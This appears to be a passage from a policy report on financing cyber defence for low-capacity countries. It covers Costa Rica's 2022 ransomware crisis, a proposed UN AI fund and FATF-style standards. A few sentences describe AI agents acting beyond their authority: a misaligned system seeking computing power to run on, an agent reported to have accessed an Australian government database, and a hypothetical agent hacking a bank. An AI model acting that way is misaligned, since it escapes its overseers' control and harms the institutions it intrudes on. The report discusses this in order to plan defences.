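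The change of government undid part of this. Rodrigo Chaves became president on 8 May and declared a national emergency the next day, the first by any country over a cyberattack. Mora and his colleagues left office after a single meeting with their successors. Mora says the emergency officials who took over had no cyber training, though he served in the outgoing government and is not a neutral witness. Conti doubled its demand to $20 million. A few weeks later another group, Hive, attacked the social security fund that runs the public hospitals, and the hospitals cancelled about 30,000 medical procedures.

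Costa Rica did not pay the hackers and permanently lost some patient records, including cancer patients' files, according to Q Costa Rica's *Costa Rica did not pay hackers, rather millions to restore data*.

### Paying before and paying after

Costa Rica's recovery plan of August 2022 came to 13.4 billion colones, then about $20 million, for seven institutions, with three-quarters for the social security fund. The institutions paid 83% from their own budgets and took the rest from the national emergency fund, according to figures in The Costa Rica News' *13 Billion Colones Will Cost Costa Rica To Rehabilitate And Rebuild Systems*. The science minister later put the government's spending at $25 million, but press reports may have confused this with the American grant that followed, which was the same size.

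The recovery bill was about 1% of what public bodies had budgeted for information technology over the previous five years. The same money could have paid for many precautions. When MICITT surveyed 226 institutions in June 2022, 188 had no specialised security staff, 99 did not require a second proof of identity at login, and 86 never tested whether they could restore their backups. If a specialist cost $40,000 a year, $20 million would have employed one in each of the 188 institutions for more than two and a half years, and a shared monitoring centre would have needed far fewer people.

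Most of the damage fell outside the government's accounts. The World Bank estimates that the economy lost 2.4% of annual output (Vergara Cobos, 2024, *Economía de la ciberseguridad para los mercados emergentes*), or about $1.7 billion, though this figure is uncertain. Costa Rica's chamber of foreign trade put losses in the first 48 hours of the customs shutdown at $125 million. At that rate, two months of disruption would have cost $3.75 billion, but much of the delayed trade presumably went ahead later, and the chamber, as an importers' lobby, has reason to choose a high number.

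Even so, prevention looks cheap. A $25 million programme would have paid for itself if it had reduced the chance of a $1.7 billion loss by 1.5 percentage points. If the true loss was only a tenth as large, the programme would have needed to reduce the chance by 15 points, which is still plausible for a country where almost half the institutions had no second login check.

The calculation is different for a foreign donor. If 1% of the loss, $17 million, fell on the donor's own companies and citizens, a $25 million grant would cost the donor more than it gained, even if the grant was certain to prevent the attack. Costa Rica's gain was large enough to justify paying or borrowing for its own defences, and the World Bank reclassified the country as high-income in 2025. A donor can justify a grant in such a case as solidarity, but seldom as a way to protect itself.

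Cooperation agreements and rehearsals cost little but helped a lot, because they allowed willing foreign partners to assist within days. The finance ministry could also have reported the intrusion two days sooner at no cost. Low-capacity countries could adopt these measures long before they can afford a monitoring centre.

Emergency help also protects future targets, a benefit the loss figures leave out, because ransomware is less profitable when victims can recover without paying. Conti and Hive together asked for between $15 million and $25 million, about as much as the recovery cost, so paying may have looked tempting. But one security expert quoted by Q Costa Rica puts the chance of getting a working key at 70% at best, and a victim who pays still has to repair the weaknesses that let the attackers in. Members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a US-led group that grew to over 70 states,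 agreed in 2023 that governments should not pay ransoms.

### What changed afterwards

In 2023 the United States announced $25 million for Costa Rica, mainly to build a national security operations centre. The State Department's cyber bureau, which lost staff in 2025, was to carry out the work with MICITT, according to Security Magazine. The OAS helped write a new cybersecurity strategy, as it had in 2017 (MICITT (2023)). Radu (2025), in *Countering Ransomware*, reports that the centre now exists, public bodies must report incidents to the response team, and the government has tools to protect the outer edge of ministries' networks. Radu also finds that Costa Rica, like many of its neighbours, still lacks a complete set of institutions for cybersecurity.

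Other evidence from those years is less encouraging. The state auditor's *Informe de auditoría de carácter especial sobre la seguridad de la información* (Contraloría General de la República, 2023) found that the health ministry was not managing cybersecurity risk a year after the attack. In January 2023 attackers encrypted 12 servers at the transport ministry. Later that year President Chaves said the country's defences were stronger than ever (The Record, *President describes a Costa Rica armed for cyberdefense*). Both the audit and the president may be right, because a country with very weak defences can improve them a great deal and remain easy to attack. A new wave of ransomware hit important institutions in 2024.

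No one knows how many attacks the aid prevented. Radu compared Costa Rica with Australia, France and Singapore, and found that recorded ransomware incidents had fallen slightly in Australia, fallen by 21% in France and stayed level in Singapore. No comparable count existed for Costa Rica, the only one of the four that depends on donors. Worldwide ransom payments fell by 35% in 2024, to $813 million, but mainly because of police action against the criminals' platforms and money laundering, and better defences everywhere.

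### What maturity scores record

Donors often judge a country's progress by its score for cyber "maturity". The University of Oxford's model covers policy, culture, skills, law and technology, with five stages in each, from "start-up", where almost nothing exists, to "dynamic", where institutions adapt quickly to new threats. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, publishes the Global Cybersecurity Index, which scores governments out of 100 on their laws, technical bodies, organisation, training and cooperation. Estonia's e-Governance Academy publishes a third measure, the National Cyber Security Index.

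The three assessments of Costa Rica conflicted. The country rose from 115th to 76th in the last ITU index before the attack, but Hernandez Rojas complains in the bill that the measures behind this rise had not led to effective protection of public databases. The Oxford model, which the OAS and the Inter-American Development Bank applied at about the same time, was much more accurate. It placed Costa Rica at the lowest stage for protecting critical infrastructure and managing a crisis. In the Estonian index, Costa Rica fell from 48th in 2020 to 60th in 2022 and has since ranked 71st, despite its new monitoring centre. A rank can fall because other countries improve or because the index's methods change.

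These indices mostly record whether something exists. The e-Governance Academy's *Costa Rica* gives the country the maximum three points for having a strategy, and the evidence required is a valid official document. A country would earn the same points however little money it put behind the strategy. This makes strategies attractive for donors to fund, since they are cheap to write and raise the score within a year. The number of Latin American and Caribbean states with a strategy rose from 12 in 2020 to 20 in 2023. An analyst quoted by Americas Quarterly saw many PowerPoint presentations but "so little action".

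National scores also hide the weakest institutions, which are often the ones that intruders find. Costa Rica's auditors identified weak institutions better than any index by examining particular systems and naming the faults. They found serious weaknesses at the finance ministry in 2019 and in the social security fund's patient record system in early 2022, and these two bodies suffered most in the attacks. Donors could pay for more audits of this kind and make later instalments depend on repairs.

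Scores for cybersecurity commitment are somewhat informative. Vergara Cobos used AI to search millions of online articles in 98 languages and built a database of over 30,000 publicly known incidents. Between 2014 and 2023, the yearly number of incidents tripled in countries that started with weak commitments to cybersecurity and doubled in those that started with strong ones. But countries with strong commitments tend to be richer, and they may differ in other ways that affect both the attacks and the news coverage of them.

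Donors could judge results more easily if they measured how well defences work in practice, for example by tracking how many days institutions take to install an urgent update, how long intruders stay unnoticed and what share of backups can be restored in a surprise test. Health officials already time their response to outbreaks in a similar way with the 7-1-7 target.

allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) argues that African states have enough treaties but too little practice in working together. The African Union's cyber convention came into force in 2023, but the article's best example of success is a police operation, Serengeti 2.0, in which 18 African countries and Britain made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million in the summer of 2025. The recovered money is a real result, though arrests alone do not show that fraud declined. The article proposes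 a regular African exercise modelled on NATO's Locked Shields, which had about 4,000 participants from 41 countries in 2026. Costa Rica's experience with rehearsals supports the idea.

### Where the money stalls

Trained staff are hard to keep. A bank or a foreign company can usually pay a security analyst several times a ministry's salary, and training makes the analyst more employable. If a donor trains 20 analysts and a third of those remaining leave each year, about six are left after three years. If a pay supplement halved the rate of departure, nearly 12 would remain. Donors dislike paying salaries because there is no obvious date to stop. The country loses less if the analysts move to local banks and telephone companies, which also need protection, than if they emigrate. An office can also lose its staff after an election, as Mora's departure showed.

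Advice is abundant. ITU (2025) lists 37 organisations as contributors to its guide to writing a national strategy, including consultancies, development banks and regional bodies. A joint guide is better than 37 separate ones, but a ministry with five security staff may still have to receive delegations from many of these organisations and fill in a different assessment for each, which takes time away from protecting its network. Donors could share one assessment and let a single donor lead in each country, with the others paying to fill the gaps. The Global Forum's database makes this possible if donors are willing.

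Corruption damages cyber defence more directly. The Atlantic Council paper, whose author spent 13 years overseeing technology projects in former Soviet states, explains why software purchases are easy for corrupt officials to exploit. A supplier bills a ministry $1 million for genuine licences, installs pirated copies that cost almost nothing and shares the difference with the official who approved the order. Auditors who check quantity, delivery and price find nothing wrong. But the software's maker does not know the ministry is a customer, so the ministry rarely receives updates and published flaws stay unpatched.

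Aid-funded projects can also be vulnerable to corruption and pirated software. Pakistan's tax authority used a 2019 World Bank loan to spend $80 million on its data centre in Karachi. An American diplomat then accused the authority of using pirated American software there. In 2021 intruders broke into the centre's more than 1,500 computers, reportedly through pirated and unsupported software. The authority has never named the supplier. The paper reviewed 23 national strategies from Africa and the Asia-Pacific, and none mentions corruption or pirated software. Neither does the 2018 edition of the ITU's guide.

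Ukrainian officials estimated that more than 80% of network software was pirated or unsupported in 2014. By 2020 the share had fallen to about 20%. During those years the government moved its purchasing to ProZorro, a public website that shows every bid. The paper gives ProZorro much of the credit for the fall, and open bidding does make it harder to sell pirated software to the government. The evidence is weaker for the paper's further claim that ProZorro protected Ukraine from Russian hackers after 2022, because Western governments and software companies were also giving intensive help at the time. Russian hackers also caused a power cut in October 2022.

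Donors can avoid much of the problem by buying licences from the maker in the recipient's name, so that updates arrive automatically. Theft is therefore a practical reason for aid in kind that the economic models and the student experiment left out. But licences need renewing, and before 2014 Ukrainian ministries often chose the most expensive products and then could not pay the annual fees. One company refused to sell to an American-funded project until a ministry settled its debts. Donors should agree with recipients at the start on who will pay for renewals.

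### Tools that governments can turn on critics

Donors who strengthen a government's cyber defences may also increase its control over its own people. A system that monitors ministry networks for intruders can also show which official has been writing to a journalist. Equipment that inspects a country's internet traffic can block opposition websites as well as malicious software.

Cybercrime laws can also be misused. Nigerian police repeatedly used a vague "cyberstalking" clause in a 2015 law to arrest journalists. West Africa's regional court ruled in 2022 that the clause violated freedom of expression, and Nigeria's parliament narrowed it in 2024. The cybersecurity models that donors promote may add to the danger. *Five tests for risk-based approaches to national cybersecurity in resource-constrained environments* (2022), from the Blavatnik School of Government, observes that the most powerful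 states have shaped ideas of what national cybersecurity should look like, and that emerging economies that can afford it invest heavily in militarising theirs. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Americas Quarterly that making cybersecurity a defence issue is sometimes the best way to get money for it.

In 2021 UN members agreed that cyber capacity-building should respect human rights and come without conditions. A donor who takes the second principle literally cannot enforce the first. Some donors instead check for human rights risks in advance. British officials, for example, must do this before they help foreign police or security services, and can refuse or change the project.

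Donors' choice of tools is probably a stronger safeguard against misuse than any promise. Tested backups, installed updates and second login checks stop a large share of ordinary attacks and cannot be used to spy on critics. Monitoring deserves more caution, and donors could limit it to the government's own networks, require staff to delete records after a set period and insist on an auditor outside the security services. Where the government is the threat, money is safer with the non-profit groups that the Common Good Cyber Fund supports, because they can protect journalists without going through a ministry.

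### Access to defensive AI models

States without their own AI developer can still use AI to find and repair flaws. The most independent way is to run an open-weight model on local machines, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in. This keeps a list of the country's weaknesses out of foreign hands, but it needs hardware and skilled staff, and open models lag behind the best ones. A government can also ask a leading developer for restricted access to stronger models, or let a partner state or security company run them on its behalf. Small states will bargain better as a group, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues more broadly that middle powers are stronger together. The models need not be expensive to use, since the median attack run on the British test network cost $168. Repairing flaws is harder, so a donor that pays for access should also pay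 for technicians.

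## Proposals for an international AI fund

The UN's main plan for helping poorer countries with AI is a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for computing power, data and training. Secretary-General António Guterres has been promoting it. Donors who want a shared way to pay for defences abroad might hope to use the fund, but it was not designed for defence, and by late November 2026 it still did not exist.

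### Two years of planning

An AI advisory body that Guterres had set up recommended the fund in September 2024. According to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, the fund would collect donations from public and private groups and focus on the countries with the least money for AI. The advisory body thought no existing global fund had both the size and the mandate for this. It considered the UN's pooled funds a poor fit because they had trouble raising private money, had little expertise in AI and did not always pay governments directly.

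Governments were more cautious. In the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted the same month, they asked Guterres only for options for voluntary financing. He replied in July 2025 with the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion.

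The schedule then slipped. On 6 July 2026 Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva for all member states, and promised to submit recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly "shortly" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, said the same day that the fund "won't be set up until September" (Donmez 2026). She said it was part of a wider UN reform and would carry over into the session beginning that month. She also thought it too early to discuss figures, although Guterres had named one five months earlier. On 17 July, in Shanghai, Guterres again promised the recommendations "soon" (Berker 2026, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*).

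The new session of the UN General Assembly opened with no AI fund in place. In his speech, President Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The speech makes it less likely that the United States, the largest contributor to the Pandemic Fund, would pay into an AI fund, even though paying for computers and training in Malawi would not control anyone's AI.

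On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres still described the fund as something he had proposed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). No government or company appears to have pledged money to it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor may have other priorities. The UN does support a network of 27 centres in five regions for cooperation on AI capacity-building (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)), but it shares knowledge rather than money.

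The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). If governments set up the fund around then and it moved as fast as the Pandemic Fund did, it would make its first awards in March 2028. By early 2030 it would have paid out about a quarter of the project money it had approved.

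### How the fund would work

Guterres's plan sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable internet and electricity, few people with AI expertise, and no workable government strategy for AI. Tier 4 countries train large models themselves. The fund would try to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years, by which time each would have some computing capacity in its universities or ministries, a few AI professionals, and early trials in areas such as health and farming. Private investors avoid the lowest tiers because the returns are too low for the risk, so the money would come mainly as grants.

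A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other groups, including recipients, would guide the fund, and independent panels would assess its investments. The plan doesn't fix the number of seats for recipients, so they might have much less say than on the Pandemic Fund's board. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and close once it had met its goals.

The United Nations report suggests several ways to raise the money, including a voluntary contribution from large technology platforms of 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower one, which is about a quarter of the world's annual output. The model is the airline ticket levy that supports Unitaid, which has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006. But governments impose that levy, whereas a platform could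 leave a voluntary scheme if its rivals declined to join.

Bonds look more useful for hardening because they turn long-term pledges into immediate cash. With Gavi's vaccine bonds, donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi spends the proceeds at once. The donors' later payments repay the investors. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. If donors pledged $100 million a year for ten years and investors wanted 4% interest, the fund could raise about $811 million today, and the donors would in effect pay $189 million to have it early. That may be a fair price for defences that would lose much of their value if they arrived after stronger AI systems. However, donors would still be paying in year ten for equipment that had worn out in year five.

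Another option is a debt swap, in which a creditor would cancel some or all of a country's debt if the country invested an equivalent amount in AI. A government that would have repaid a $50 million debt could spend that money on servers and staff instead. If it was never going to repay, the creditor gives up almost nothing and the government must find $50 million to invest that it doesn't have.

The plan also includes a service to match gifts in kind with countries that need them. Companies could supply computing credits or training cheaply, and in return they would gain new customers and could recruit local specialists. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's reliance on private investment risks deepening poorer countries' dependence on the companies that already dominate AI. Letting donors recruit would be especially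 awkward in computer security, because ministries already lose analysts to better-paid jobs. Dependence is less of a worry with donated licensed software, since the recipient needs the maker's updates anyway.

### How little of it is for defence

Guterres's plan reserves no money for defence. Recipients would spend their grants on skills, computing power, data, AI models and national strategies. The plan includes secure data storage in basic infrastructure, but otherwise mentions network security mainly as a legal issue for countries moving from tier 2 to tier 3. Those countries are well ahead of the ones the fund would serve.

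Recipients could still choose to spend some of their grants on security. If each spent 5%, a $3 billion fund would provide $150 million for it. According to the plan, most recipients would probably be among the 92 states that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked or small islands. Divided equally among the 92, the $150 million would come to about $1.6 million each, enough to employ ten security specialists for four years at $40,000 a year.

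The omission matters because the fund would also give attackers more to steal. Criminals already break into cloud accounts to run AI models at the owner's expense, and a misaligned AI system looking for somewhere to run would get more use from a new AI cluster than from an old university server. Participants at Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A single security team could guard a pool serving ten countries, but a break-in could affect all of them. Donors should therefore make monitoring and access controls a condition of every grant for computing equipment. If these added 10% to the price, a $20 million cluster would cost $2 million more.

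Guterres has recently linked the fund more closely to safety. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* describes the fund as helping countries develop the skills and institutions to oversee AI. At Bridgetown he also asked governments to start talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks, with support for countries that cannot apply it alone. He wants to strengthen each country's ability to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. Such tests are worth paying for because AI systems can perform much worse in some languages than in others. Leading speech-recognition systems have error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba, according to Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026). But being able to test AI systems does not help a ministry install security updates faster, so a fund for AI oversight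 would not necessarily pay for hardening.

### Capacity or safety

Organisers of the Geneva dialogue spent six months consulting governments, companies, academics and civil society groups, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* and IT-Online (2026) report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

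This could mean that governments care less about safety, but many may have wanted both safety and capacity-building. The consultation form let respondents select up to four themes for urgent action, according to the submission from GSA (2026), a coalition of civil society groups from the global South. If the rankings come from counting these choices, and 90 out of 100 governments chose capacity-building and 88 chose safety, capacity-building would come first even though most governments chose both. Governments may also have favoured capacity-building because many UN members would receive money for it, while most companies and universities would not.

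Hardening could appeal to both sides, because an incident response team in a low-capacity country adds to the state's capacity and makes people safer. The dialogue's two chairs did not single it out. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that their summary, published in September, records calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. A government that wants a response team could ask for one under "institutions", which is broad enough to include it. GSA wants the UN to build on the proposed fund and to track the money, which would at least show whether any went to defence.

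### Lessons from nine older funds

*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led study, examines how to design a fund for AI in poorer countries. The team reviewed ways of paying for health, climate, infrastructure and technology projects, then compared nine funds, including Gavi, the Global Fund and the Green Climate Fund. They deliberately chose funds that all finance public goods in poorer countries but differ in sector and mandate. A feature shared by such different funds is less likely to be specific to one area, such as vaccines or forests, and more likely to suit AI too.

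The study arrives at five principles:

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Governance | Independent review, varied donors, and no contributor with more than 20% of the votes |
| Predictable finance | Replenishment every three to five years, early payments where needed, and a reserve covering 12 months of spending |
| Measurement | A few clear indicators that can change as evidence comes in |
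| Local ownership | Investment plans that countries write and endorse, with outside money adding to domestic effort |
| Integrity | Up-to-date financial reports, random audits, protection for whistleblowers and rules on conflicts of interest |

Under the study's procedure, a country would prepare an investment plan, and a board with equal representation would review it together with independent experts. An approved project would receive money for an initial period, usually 12 months, and further payments would depend on results.

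Velasco and colleagues call their conclusions hypotheses and warn that nobody has tested them on AI. They found no published research on which kinds of financing build AI capacity in low-income countries. They also say they drew on the nine funds selectively. This is a weakness because their method can show that a feature is common among established funds but not that it made them succeed, since funds that failed may have had it too.

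Capping a donor's votes reduces its influence over decisions but leaves the fund just as exposed if the donor withdraws. The United States, for example, is by far the Pandemic Fund's largest donor but has only one vote on its board, well within the cap. The study lists reliance on a few donors among the causes of failure, and its 12-month reserve would help with that. But a fund that planned to spend $3 billion over four years would need to keep $750 million, a quarter of its money, in reserve.

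The study's principles are also hard to reconcile with Guterres's plan. They include regular replenishment, which suits a long-lasting fund, but he wants the fund to close once it has reached its goals. The Oxford model is better for defence, because someone has to monitor networks and renew licences every year.

### What a defence fund would have to settle

None of these UN proposals includes a separate fund for defence against AI-enabled threats. The nearest existing model is the Common Good Cyber Fund, which supports non-profit organisations but not governments. Creating a larger fund would require answers to several questions that neither Guterres's plan nor the Oxford study addresses.

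The fund should not require proof that AI was involved. A hospital whose files are locked usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the malicious software, and the same backups would help either way. The fund could cover any weakness that AI makes easier to exploit, in computer networks, laboratories or outbreak detection. Its mandate should also explicitly include threats from AI systems that act without authorisation. Otherwise the fund might refuse to help a country remove places in its networks where such systems could hide, on the grounds that nobody had attacked it.

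Eligible spending could include software licences, tested backups, incident response staff, security audits, inventories of dangerous pathogens and customer checks by DNA suppliers. It should exclude tools for intercepting private messages, which a government could use against its critics. The Oxford principle that outside money should not replace domestic effort is sensible for hospital security, since a government has its own reasons to protect its hospitals. The principle matters less for work such as cleaning up hijacked machines that attack people abroad, because there is probably little domestic spending to replace.

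The fund's decision-making should not be fully open, because a candid application for help with cyber defence would list a country's weaknesses, and publishing it would help attackers. The fund could publish each grant's size and general purpose, and let only a small technical panel see the application details. Donor governments should probably not see those details, since some of them spy on other countries.

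Waiting for a formal emergency declaration before releasing money can waste weeks. Costa Rica declared its emergency in 2022 about three weeks after the intrusion at the finance ministry came to light. A fund might release up to $1 million within a day if a national response team reported that an essential service had stopped and a security firm under contract confirmed it. An expert panel could have three days to approve up to $10 million more. Thirty small payments and six large ones in a year would cost at most $90 million. But a flaw in widely used software could hit 40 countries in the same week, and paying each of them $10 million would cost $400 million. The fund should decide in advance which services to help first, perhaps hospitals and payment systems.

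An intrusion by an AI agent might not stop any service, and low-capacity countries would often depend on somebody else to tell them about it. A warning from the developer or from a foreign response team should therefore also be enough to release money. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

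The fund could pay at once and recover the cost from the developer later. allAfrica reported that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed when asked in Bridgetown that an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. The fund could realistically recover money only where investigators could identify the developer and a court could make it pay, so it should not count on this income.

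The 20% cap on voting shares would not protect recipients by itself, because three donors with 20% each could outvote everyone else together. Requiring separate majorities of donors and recipients would prevent this. With nine votes on each side, at least five donors and five recipients would have to approve a project. This would slow decisions, so the board should set the rules for emergencies and leave individual payments to staff and experts.

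The fund would also have to define success. The United Nations report suggests paying grants in stages as countries reach agreed targets, as the Global Fund does. It praises a German training programme for officials, reporting that over 87% of graduates implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. The number of strategies would be a poor measure of defence, since Costa Rica had a strategy before its crisis. The number of reported attacks would be worse, because ministries would report fewer incidents if each one reduced their funding. Surprise tests are harder to manipulate. For example, if a country could restore 40% of its backups when the grant began, the fund could pay the next instalment once an outside tester found that it could restore 70%. The fund could publish the result without naming the institutions that failed.

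### How far $3 billion would go

Guterres called public spending on AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" compared with last year's private investment in AI infrastructure, which approached half a trillion dollars. His own target is about 0.6% of that sum. But the cost of defending low-capacity countries is a better comparison, and it varies greatly by type of defence. The table uses estimates from earlier sections and makes the very rough assumption that each of the 92 vulnerable states needs a cyber programme as large as the $25 million American grant to Costa Rica.

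| Purpose | Estimated cost | What $3 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the gap in pandemic preparedness | $15 billion a year | About ten weeks |
| A $25 million cyber programme in each of 92 vulnerable states | $2.3 billion, once | All of them, with $700 million left |
| AI-assisted checks on every buyer of synthetic DNA worldwide | $33–100 million a year | 30 to 90 years |

The cyber figure is the least certain. A small island needs much less than Costa Rica, with its five million people, while Ethiopia, with over a hundred million, needs more. The figure also leaves out running costs. If those came to 20% of the initial cost, or $460 million a year, the remaining $700 million would last about a year and a half. Still, $3 billion could make a large difference to cyber defence and DNA screening, but only a very small one to disease surveillance. A defence fund of this size should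 therefore leave most surveillance to the Pandemic Fund and ordinary health budgets.

Other announcements of AI money for poorer countries are larger but less certain, and also mainly for development. In April 2025 African leaders proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. The United Nations report warns that several recent announcements did not identify a source of funding, and that 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might get nothing from any of them. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies launched in Paris in 2025, started with $400 million for datasets and open-source tools.

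Private pledges for AI resilience range from the $2 million Societal Resilience Fund to the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion, which also covers other causes. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge is more than eight times the UN's target.

### A window in an existing fund

A new fund needs a trustee, a board, a legal agreement with each agency that will spend its money, and rules that donors and recipients can accept. An existing fund already has these and could open a "window", a part of the fund with its own purpose and budget, as the UN's Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund has done for digital projects. Saving a year or two of preparation could matter more for hardening than having a perfectly designed institution.

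Two existing funds could divide the work. The Pandemic Fund pays for laboratories and outbreak detection, and a biosecurity funding window could also pay for secure pathogen collections and officials to receive reports of suspicious DNA orders. The World Bank's cyber trust fund advises governments on network security. It could move from funding studies to funding equipment and staff, but it would need far more money and new rules. A single window for both would be harder to run, because experts on disease surveillance are seldom qualified to judge a plan for securing a tax office's computers.

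Separate budgets would also make it easier for donors to report their contributions, since spending that mainly protects the donor is hard to count as aid. A donor could report its contribution to the main fund as aid and pay into the defence window from a security budget. Recipients could then see which money was for their needs and which was for the donors' security. This might ease the fear, common among World Bank borrowers, that donors' priorities will displace their own.

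The defence window may only divert money from the main fund. If a government pays $50 million into the window and cuts its payment to the main fund by the same amount, the money for network security comes at the expense of disease laboratories. The fund could accept money for the window only from donors that maintain their main contributions. Some would refuse, making the window smaller, but more of the money it received would be new. Companies and foundations that have never given to the main fund could pay into the window without raising this problem. Few technology companies have given to epidemic funds, and they know network security well.

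A funding window within an existing fund would also share that fund's weaknesses. A window in the Pandemic Fund might pay out as slowly as the rest of the fund, so it would need its own timetable and emergency reserve. Its funding would also be only as secure as the main fund's relations with its largest donor. If governments ever create the Global Fund for AI, a separate defence window would matter less than a rule that no recipient gets computing equipment without the means to protect it.

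## Minimum standards and shared fixes as alternatives to aid

Aid has to reach weak countries one at a time, and it can stop after any election in a donor country. Governments could instead set a minimum standard and penalise states that miss it, or repair the software and machines that every country uses. Efforts to stop money laundering and keep air travel safe both rely on minimum standards, and they show how penalties affect poor states.

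### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 and several other governments set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It faces the same weak-link problem as network security, because thieves send stolen money through whichever country has the weakest checks.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how FATF assesses a country. About five specialists in law, finance and policing from other countries study its rules, then spend roughly ten working days in the country checking whether the rules work. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members debate the specialists' report and agree on its wording. According to FATF (2025), a country with serious faults then has a year to start correcting them, with outside support. If it does too little, FATF names it publicly.

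Countries that have agreed to a repair plan go on the "grey list". The "black list" is for the worst cases, which in late 2026 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and asks banks to make extra checks on business with Myanmar. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that FATF has warned Myanmar, where large scam centres operate, that it will consider countermeasures there too if the country makes no further progress by February 2027.

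Grey-listing works through banks and restricts no transactions by itself. Many banks automatically raise a listed country's risk rating when FATF publishes its list. They then check payments more closely, and some foreign banks cut their ties. To get off the list, a country has to complete its plan and pass another inspection. This took Côte d'Ivoire from October 2024 to October 2026. Burkina Faso made its commitment in February 2021 and left the list in October 2025.

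The lists make governments act. By October 2024, FATF had publicly named 112 jurisdictions, and 85 of them had made the required reforms and left the process, according to SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence service. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing led banks to move money away and significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. But laws are easier to pass than to enforce. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that assessors had given the lowest effectiveness rating to 84% of the outcomes they examined in the least developed countries (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*).

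Researchers disagree about how much FATF listing harms a country. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated a large fall in money coming in from abroad. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, cast doubt on the idea that banks punish listed countries. Banks consult many other lists and buy detailed profiles of individual customers from specialist firms, so a country's place on FATF's list may add little to what they know. Governments may still reform because they fear punishment, even if banks seldom impose it.

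Lagarda and Verastegui used quarterly data on 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, and looked for a sudden change when FATF published its decision. Inflows through banks and other formal channels fell by 1.3–2.6% of a quarter's output, mainly in emerging and developing economies. Countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list. In Malawi, whose quarterly output is about $3 billion, an average effect would be a fall of $39–78 million a quarter, compared with $25 million in total for the American cyber grant to Costa Rica. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because the lost inflows would include loans that had to be repaid.

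The study is more convincing than work with annual data, in which other events easily hide the effect, because it focuses on publication dates. However, it cannot measure money that moves to cash dealers or cryptocurrency when banks become difficult to use. If much money moves this way, listing costs the economy less than the estimate suggests, but more money becomes hard for investigators to trace, so penalizing a country for weak controls can weaken them further.

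FATF has partly accepted the complaint that its lists are hard on poor states. Under the criteria for its current round of assessments (FATF 2024), it gives priority for active review to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. It will not put a least developed country under active review unless it agrees that the country poses a significant risk, and it may then allow the country two years to fix the problems instead of one. FATF expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists.

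The exemption makes sense for money laundering, since a small banking system can hide only a limited amount of money. It would make less sense for computer networks or DNA suppliers. An AI agent can run on a server in a tiny economy, and a single DNA supplier that doesn't check its customers can ship a dangerous order anywhere.

### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise air safety. Its inspectors work through standard questions in eight areas, including pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which its arrangements are satisfactory (Deneys 2026). ICAO publishes the scores.

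ICAO cannot ground an airline, so the penalties come from other governments. If the American regulator finds a country's supervision inadequate, that country's airlines cannot add routes to the United States. The European Union bans some airlines altogether, and in some cases it bans every airline a state supervises. These penalties are easy to apply because a foreign aircraft needs permission to land.

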